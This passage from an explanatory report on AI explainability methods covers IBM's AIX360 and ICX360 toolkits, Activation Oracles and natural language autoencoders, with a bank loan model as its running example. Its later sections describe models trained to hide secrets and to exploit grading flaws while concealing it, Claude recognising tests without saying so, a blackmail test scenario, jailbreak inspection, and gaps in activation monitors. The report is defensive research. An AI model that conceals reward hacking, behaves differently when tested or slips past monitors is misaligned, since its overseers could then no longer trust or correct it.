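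For the refused loan applicant, the method might return an approved past applicant who had late payments and a short credit history but low debt. CEM couldn't find this contrast because it can't remove a feature. The method also suits the bank's fourth question better than ProtoDash does, because it looks for similar people who received different decisions. However, the answer depends on who is in the dataset. If the closest approved applicant differs in six ways, the explanation will list all six, even if one change would have been enough.

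Grouped conditional expectation (GroupedCE) extends the individual plots that Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2013. Instead of varying one feature for one case, it varies two together and draws the model's output as a surface. For the refused applicant, whose credit history is short, the surface would have four points:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.15 | 0.25 |
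| Late payments | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The jump to 0.85 shows the interaction that SHAP divides between two scores. The user can choose the features or use a global explainer to find the most important ones. But ten features would give 45 pairs, and some of the combinations in each plot may never occur in real data.

### Explaining models that read time series

The other main addition was support for time series, such as hourly sensor readings or monthly account balances. Neighbouring readings usually rise and fall together, so changing one of them alone creates an unrealistic input. A long series also has too many separate readings for a person to review. The new version adapts three familiar methods:

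- TSLime fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the series, as LIME does for other data.
- TSSaliency adapts integrated gradients. Its baseline is a flat line at the series' average value, and it estimates the gradients by querying the model, so it doesn't need white-box access.
- TSICE changes a whole stretch of the series in a way that preserves the correlations within it, and then shows how the forecast changes.

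TSSaliency's baseline can hide important readings. Suppose a borrower's balances over three months were £200, £400 and £600. The baseline is then £400 for every month. The middle month's balance equals the baseline, so the standard formula for integrated gradients gives that month an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it.

TSICE deals most directly with the problem of unrealistic inputs. To explain a forecast of a borrower's spending, it could raise the level across a whole quarter instead of inserting one day of unusual spending. *AI Explainability 360 Toolkit for Time-Series and Industrial Use Cases* (2023), a conference tutorial, demonstrates the new methods on engine faults, energy demand and concrete strength.

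The remaining three additions are less relevant to explaining a finished model. RIPPER, an algorithm from 1995, learns IF-THEN rules from labelled data. CoFrNets are readable models based on continued fractions. The third method helps explain why an algorithm judged two sentences similar by offering alternative ways to match their words.

### One global post-hoc method

*AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, the toolkit's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, sorts the methods into categories. ProfWeight is the only method under "global post-hoc explanations", and it fits that category only loosely, since its simple model may not agree with the network. IMD is listed under "global direct explanations", but it would fit better in the post-hoc group because it describes two models that already exist.

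A bank can still use BRCG, GLRM or RIPPER as a surrogate for its finished model, but it has to measure for itself how closely the surrogate matches the model. The toolkit also still lacks the partial dependence plot, one of the oldest ways to summarise a whole model.

### The state of the toolkit in 2026

Version 0.3.0 is still the latest release. The toolkit's entry in the package index was last updated on 31 July 2023, according to *aix360*, an April 2026 report by DepScope, a service that rates software packages. DepScope gave the toolkit 0 out of 25 for maintenance and counted 385 downloads a week. That is more than the average of about 240 a week in the toolkit's first two years, based on the total that Arya and colleagues published. However, automated systems may account for many downloads.

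Developers were still updating the code in 2026. In 2024 they added Ecertify, a method for certifying the region around a case within which a local explanation holds, but they didn't publish a new release for it. In late November 2026, SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* listed the last code change as two months old, with one proposed change and no new problem reports in the previous 30 days. Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* page listed 139 contributors in March 2026, compared with 389 for the bias toolkit that IBM donated at the same time.

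Most of the toolkit's methods run on Python 3.10, but the listed setup for CEM, CEM-MAF, ProfWeight and SHAP requires Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security fixes in December 2021. According to the installation guide, users may not be able to install CEM alongside BRCG. IBM's credit tutorial uses both, so anyone who follows it with the current version will probably need two separate installations. SHAP users can avoid Python 3.6 by installing SHAP's own library, but a bank's security team may well reject the official setup for CEM and ProfWeight.

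### ICX360: explaining a language model by its prompt

None of these methods was designed to explain a paragraph of generated text. In November 2025 IBM released a separate toolkit for this, In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), which explains a language model's response by parts of its prompt. The prompt may include documents, examples and instructions as well as a question. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, describe three methods:

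| Method | Access it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | The model's text, or preferably its probabilities | A score for each sentence, phrase or word in the prompt |
| CELL | The model's text | An edited prompt that gets a different response |
| Token Highlighter | The model's gradients | A score for each token, which the user can average over longer passages |

All three give local post-hoc explanations. Wei and colleagues compare ICX360 with six other tools for explaining language models, and only ICX360 has all five features they list. The toolkit's own developers chose the features, as in IBM's 2019 comparison. Other tools already had some of them. For example, the SHAP library works with models that return only text, and the Inseq toolkit offers contrastive explanations.

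ICX360 requires a recent version of Python. On its *ICX360* page, IBM also advises users to have enough computing power, such as graphics processors, because the methods may have to run a large model many times.

### How MExGen works

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text. It is designed for tasks such as summarising a document or answering a question about one. LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, but a language model returns text. The prompt may also be thousands of words long, and each query to the model takes time and costs money.

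Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan file, and the model responds that the applicant is high risk because of missed payments and heavy debt. MExGen would explain this response in four steps.

The software divides the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, because single tokens are often too small to mean anything. The user can exclude parts that don't need a score, such as punctuation or the bank's standard instructions.

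**Removing units.** MExGen makes altered copies of the prompt by deleting one or more units from each.

**Scoring the change.** A function called a scalarizer turns the effect of each deletion into a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, the function is the average log probability of the original response:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the altered prompt, y_t is token t of the original response, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the response. The score is closer to zero when the model is more likely to repeat its original response. The simplest way to turn this into an explanation is to leave out one unit at a time and subtract the new score from the score for the full prompt. With invented numbers, the loan file might give:

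| Sentence removed | Average log probability | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | – |
| "Missed three payments last year" | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| "Debts equal 60% of income" | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| "Opened first account eight months ago" | −0.3 | 0.1 |

**Refining the important units.** MExGen rescales the importance scores ξ so that they run from −1 to 1:

ψ_s = 2(ξ_s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1

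It then splits only the top few units whose rescaled scores pass a threshold. The three sentences have rescaled scores of 1, 0.45 and −1. With a threshold of 1/3, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues used in some of their tests, MExGen would split the first two sentences into phrases and score everything again. The bank might learn that "missed three payments" mattered but "last year" did not.

This saves many queries. If scoring each sentence or phrase takes ten queries, a document with 20 sentences of five phrases each would need 1,000 queries to score all 100 phrases at once. Scoring the sentences first takes 200. Splitting the top three into phrases then leaves 17 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 320, for a total of 520.

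### Choosing what to delete and how to compare

If the loan file mentions the missed payments twice, leaving out one unit at a time may give both mentions a score near zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko designed their 2010 method to avoid this flaw. For the same reason, MExGen offers two methods that also delete units in combination.

C-LIME fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but uses only about five to ten altered copies per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands in total by default. It deletes at most two or three units at once to keep the copies close to the original prompt, which Tan and colleagues had found improves the fidelity of the explanations. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value but deletes the unit only in combination with its near neighbours.

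Both methods can still miss repetition. L-SHAP would never delete mentions on page one and page five together. C-LIME might, but it would test only some of the 4,950 pairs that 100 units form. For the larger models in their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also used the leave-one-out method to decide which sentences to split. If a document states a fact twice, the sentences containing it might therefore never be split for the more careful analysis.

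Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen runs the model on each altered prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original. It can do this with BERTScore, which uses a second language model to match the words of the two texts by meaning. The explanation then depends on that second model's measure of similarity, which might rate "high risk" and "low risk" as quite similar even though a lender's decision depends on the difference.

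The choice of score affects the rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings based on BERTScore with rankings based on the model's own probabilities. The average rank correlation was 0.58 on a summarisation task and 0.47 on a question-answering task, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They recommend using the model's probabilities when available.

### Automated tests of MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a cumulative deletion test, which measures how far the response moves from the original as tokens are removed, up to 20% of them. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for some of their eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher scores are better, but the rows use different scales, so only values within a row are comparable.

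| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, questions about a passage | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long inputs, on seven of the eight combinations, although PartitionSHAP was allowed at least as many queries. This is good evidence that MExGen finds the passages whose removal affects the response most. The leave-one-out version performed almost as well as the other two, so users who can make only a few queries would lose little by choosing it, at least on documents like these.

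In a separate comparison, C-LIME clearly beat an ordinary version of LIME that used the same units of text and the same number of queries, so its advantage doesn't come only from how it splits the text. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues could run this comparison on only one of their models.

The test suits MExGen's design, because MExGen learns from small deletions and the test measures the effect of deleting the first 20% of the text. PartitionSHAP deletes larger portions, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest this may be why it sometimes does better when more text is removed. Identifying which passages were sufficient for the response, as with a pertinent positive, would require a different test.

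### Can the model simply explain itself?

It would be much cheaper to ask the language model which parts of the prompt it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and Granite-3.3 8B, a small one from IBM. They numbered the sentences and phrases of each article, showed the model its own summary, and asked it to list the most important units in order. Then they ran the same deletion test:

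| Model and dataset | How the test measured change | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, short summaries | Probabilities | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite, short summaries | Text similarity | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek, short summaries | Text similarity | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| Granite, longer summaries | Probabilities | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite, longer summaries | Text similarity | 11.9 | 8.9 |
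| DeepSeek, longer summaries | Text similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 |

C-LIME did better in every comparison, by a factor of two or more when it could use probabilities. This would be expected if the models ranked passages by how relevant they looked to the summary, with no record of which ones had affected it. But the results in the last row are close, and the model produced its ranking in a single response, whereas C-LIME ran the model many times. Newer models might do better. The experiment tested only rankings, and an accurate score for each unit would presumably be harder for a model to produce.

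### What people thought of the explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw news articles with DistilBART's summaries and pairs of explanations, which highlighted the text in different colours. For each pair, they chose which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

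Among participants, 57% thought the explanations based on BERTScore were more faithful, and 35% chose those based on the model's probabilities. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP. They didn't significantly favour C-LIME over PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although C-LIME had scored 13.6 to PartitionSHAP's 9.4 in the automated test on the same model and dataset.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues seem too generous in saying that the survey results match their automated ones, since participants missed the biggest difference the test had found and disagreed with the recommendation to use probabilities. The survey measured plausibility, as the researchers more or less concede in the paper's section on limitations. For a bank choosing between these methods, the deletion test is the better guide.

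The same section warns that a developer could manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide bad behaviour. It suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the altered prompts and run the explainer, and should be allowed a large number of queries. An outside auditor can do this with MExGen, which requires only the ability to query the model.

### CELL: finding a prompt that changes the response

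CELL, short for Contrastive Explanations for Large Language Models, searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response in a way the user specifies. The user might want a response that contradicts the original, one that people would like less, or one with very different wording. CELL replaces a few consecutive words at a time, using a second language model to write the replacements. It then runs the target model on each edited prompt and scores the new response, stopping when it finds a large enough change or reaches its query limit. A simpler version, mCELL, works well for short prompts but takes too many queries for long ones.

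In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model answered "Airline" to a prompt about the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. When CELL changed "way" to "price", the answer became "$1,099". The search used ten of its 50 permitted queries. The software compared each answer with the original prompt and classed the first as neutral and the second as a contradiction.

This example also shows how a contrastive prompt can be uninformative. The edit changed the question, so any competent model would have changed its answer, and the result doesn't explain why the model recommended flying. A more useful edit would keep the question and change a fact, such as adding that the traveller is afraid of flying. In the loan file, if changing "missed three payments" to "missed one payment" led to an approval, the bank would learn something about how the model treats late payments.

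CELL has some advantages over CEM, IBM's earlier contrastive method. It needs only the model's text, and it can replace or contradict a fact as well as add one. Because a language model writes the replacements, the edited prompts should usually read naturally. But as with other counterfactuals, many edits will often be possible, and the one CELL finds depends on its search order and the second model's suggestions.

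### Token Highlighter: which words invite a harmful answer

Token Highlighter looks for the parts of a prompt that most affect how likely a given response is. Its main use is to inspect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The user can supply a hypothetical response, such as a sentence agreeing to help. For each token in the prompt, the importance score is the length of a gradient:

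importance_i = ‖ ∂ log p(response | prompt) / ∂e_i ‖₂

Here e_i is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A high score means a tiny change to those numbers would greatly change the probability of the response. The software can average the scores over a phrase or a sentence.

Wei and colleagues demonstrate it on a prompt that asks the model to play a warrior who trains recruits in self-defence. The last sentence asks how to teach them to injure their attackers. With an agreement to help as the hypothetical response, the scores were:

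| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks how to teach recruits to injure attackers | 0.190 |
| Sets up the role of a skilled warrior | 0.152 |
| Gives the task of teaching self-defence | 0.136 |

The harmful request ranks first, but not by much. The score is also a length, so it can't be negative, and a sentence that made the model more willing to help could get the same score as one that made it less willing. A security team would have to delete the sentence and run the model again to find out which effect it had. Since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, it may not predict what happens when someone removes a whole word.

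Token Highlighter is the only method in ICX360 that needs white-box access, and it uses that access only to trace a response back to the prompt. Wei and colleagues note that the toolkit has no methods based on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. They also left out methods that explain a response using the model's internal activations, which other researchers have begun to translate into ordinary language.

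## Language models trained to explain other models, 2023 to 2026

The methods in ICX360 trace a response back to the words of the prompt, so they can't directly show what the model inferred from them. Suppose a loan file never states the applicant's sex, but a bank's language model infers that she is a woman, and this affects its answer. A list of important phrases might not reveal the problem. The inference may be in the model's activations, but these are lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can read. Since 2023, researchers have used other language models as explainers, which answer in sentences. The newer ones take the target model's activations as input, which requires white-box access.

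### Describing one neuron at a time

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older language model. A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs one number for each token. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's output at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.

To score a description, OpenAI used a language model as a simulator. The simulator saw the description and a passage, but not the neuron's real outputs, and had to predict them. The score was based on how well the predicted and real outputs correlated. With invented numbers, two descriptions of one neuron might compare like this:

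| Word | Real output | Predicted from "late payment" | Predicted from "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| missed | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| payments | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| again | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **0.54** |

This scoring needs no human judge, so researchers can apply it to huge numbers of neurons. But it only tests whether a description predicts when the neuron responds, and a neuron could respond to every late payment without affecting the loan decision.

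### Learning from older explanation methods

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to predict what existing explanation procedures would find. They used three kinds of question:

| Question | Where the training answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What kind of input activates this feature? | An automated description, like those for neurons |
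| What happens if some activations come from a different prompt? | Swapping the activations and running the target model |
| What happens without these words? | Deleting the words and running the target model |

A feature here is a direction in the activations that tends to respond to one concept. The researchers took their features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many such directions. They ask about a feature by inserting the numbers that represent it into the explainer's prompt in place of a word. For the other two questions, the explainer must predict whether the target's output would change and what the new output would be.

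The target model stays fixed while training adjusts the explainer to minimise

Loss = −average of log p(E | q)

Here q is a question, E is the older procedure's answer, and p is the probability the explainer assigns to that answer. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the explainers to handle new questions.

The study mainly tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and one of the explainers was a trained copy of it. The table's scores for new features come from a language model that compared the explainers' descriptions with reference descriptions. The last column gives the simulator's correlation, multiplied by 100, for whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training.

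| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target's own copy | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
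| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, and they found the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. But the earlier version of Llama did just as well as the target's own copy. The 70B model also improved greatly after the researchers trained a converter to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's format. So much of the advantage may come from using the same internal format, and little from anything like self-knowledge. A bank that wanted an explainer would still do best to start from a copy of its own model.

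The answers used for training limit what these explainers can offer. Answers about swapped activations and deleted words come from real experiments on the target model, but the feature descriptions come from another automated method that may be wrong. Someone who can run the target model can also delete "missed three payments" from the loan file and see how the output changes, as MExGen does. A trained explainer would therefore mainly save time when there are many such questions.

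*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a much larger version. The plan is to train one model on a large and varied collection of experiments on a target model, then on tasks with verifiable answers. Auditors could then ask it, for example, whether the target treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. Steinhardt published this research plan in July 2026, without results.

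### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) built on earlier explainers of this kind, which were trained for narrower tasks.

The auditor first runs the target model on a prompt and saves its activations from one layer. The auditor then writes a second prompt for the oracle, containing the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question. For the loan file, the question might be "Does the model think the applicant is a woman?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

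h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added part as long as h, so activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. This third kind needs no labels, so the examples can be made from any text. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer processor for a 70-billion-parameter model.

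The hardest tests used models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Its lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, on another model that followed hidden instructions written in code. The oracle was not trained on activations from these retrained models, and the secret words were not in the text, so it couldn't have succeeded by copying.

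Still, the oracle is right only 21% of the time, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which answers to believe. On one of the three types of secret, the oracle also did worse than a method that needs no access to the target's internals. That method gets the target to complete a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

Karvonen and colleagues also used an oracle to find out what retraining had changed in a model. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and asked the oracle about the difference. For a model retrained on risky financial advice, the oracle identified the subject even though the prompt was unrelated to it. On each of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods, and on three they matched or beat the best method of any kind.

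### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers, though the researchers had used only a basic training recipe.

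Their main method, developed at Anthropic, needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor, which sees only that text, tries to turn it back into the activation. Each training step works as follows:

1. Save an activation h from the target model at one token.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of it.
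3. Have the reconstructor produce an activation ĥ from each description.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Starting the main training directly from copies of the target didn't work, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text stopped. They then trained both copies on these lists before the main training.

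Reconstruction matters because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The reconstructor provides an indirect check. If the verbalizer described an activation from the loan file as coming from a recipe, the reconstructor would probably rebuild the wrong activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

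FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error was 0.3, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the preliminary training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This measure of fidelity doesn't depend on whether people find the text convincing, but it measures how much information the text carries, not whether the text is true. The two models could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also raise the score by repeating the input text. It sometimes quotes sentences, but many inputs are too long for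 its descriptions to repeat in full.

A false statement can also help the reconstructor. If the loan file mentions missed card payments and the verbalizer writes "missed mortgage payments", the rebuilt activation may still be close to the original. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever determined the loan decision.

### What the autoencoders found in Claude

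Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they could check directly. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

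The researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether any description referred to being tested. This method flagged more than 5% of the responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

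Nobody can directly observe whether Claude recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurement changed as expected when the tests became more realistic. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, and the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all of them. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects something real, but not that its numbers are exact, and the researchers recommend using them only for comparisons.

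In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Its developers had trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study that listed flaws in the models that grade AI answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents with an autoencoder could find the cause without the training data, but having a sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve agents' results.

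The result is impressive, but the verbalizer was a copy of the misbehaving model, so its mention of the Oxford study may have come partly from documents it had memorized, as well as from the activation. This hardly matters for an audit, because the target has memorized the same documents, but it would matter to a loan applicant who needs to know what affected one particular answer. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the grading models.

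### Invented claims

The main objection to all these explainers is that a fluent language model can make false claims or guess from context. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about what the text contained. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

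They report that the autoencoders made false claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly constant throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text, which makes them sound convincing and harder to spot.

These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The claims auditors care about most, such as "the model suspects a test", can't be checked this way and could have a higher or lower error rate.

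*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study by another group, tested whether training for reconstruction makes descriptions more accurate. It counted a description as implausible if it clearly didn't fit the text, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7% when the verbalizer started out writing implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% when the verbalizer started out writing more plausible ones. Anthropic's much larger models may behave differently, and their rate of false claims didn't get worse. But better reconstruction did little to remove false claims in either study, so a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that any particular sentence in a description is true.

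Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several ways to decide which claims to trust:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust general themes over specific details | Themes were more often correct |
| See whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens | Recurring claims were more often correct |
| Delete a claim and rebuild the activation | Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results for single claims were noisy |

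None of these proves that a claim is right. An explainer that consistently misread loan files could repeat the same false theme at every token.

A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes with it. The researchers edit the description, rebuild activations from the old and new versions, and add the difference to the target's activations. In one test, Claude normally completed a rhyme with "rabbit". When the description was edited to be about a mouse, Claude used "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time, though some of the lines were garbled.

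A second test is more convincing because the edited word was not one that Claude would output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

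The bank could use this check on its own model. If a description says the applicant is probably a woman, the bank could change "woman" to "man", add the resulting difference, and see whether the risk rating changes. A change would be evidence of discrimination that doesn't depend on trusting the explainer. If the rating stays the same, the model may have inferred the applicant's sex without using it, or the edit may have failed, as it did about half the time with the rhyme.

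Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, argues for treating every such description as a candidate until an intervention confirms it. In experiments on GPT-2, Munigety found 15 features that responded strongly to particular names in a task about choosing the right name. Removing all 15 at once still left the model correct on 98% of the prompts. This shows that information can be easy to find in a model's activations even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

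### Use in monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason he gives is that developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

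Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team doesn't yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can still be useful as a second check, because they may catch problems that never appear in the model's output. Investigating a false alarm takes some time, but if the monitor were the only check, any problem it missed would go undetected.

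The computation required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor that uses one on long conversations can therefore describe only some of the tokens. If signs of a problem appear at 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. This seems to have happened in one of Anthropic's own tests, where Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer. Claude stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where Claude said so. Sampling more tokens might not have solved the problem, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to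 that passage didn't mention a test.
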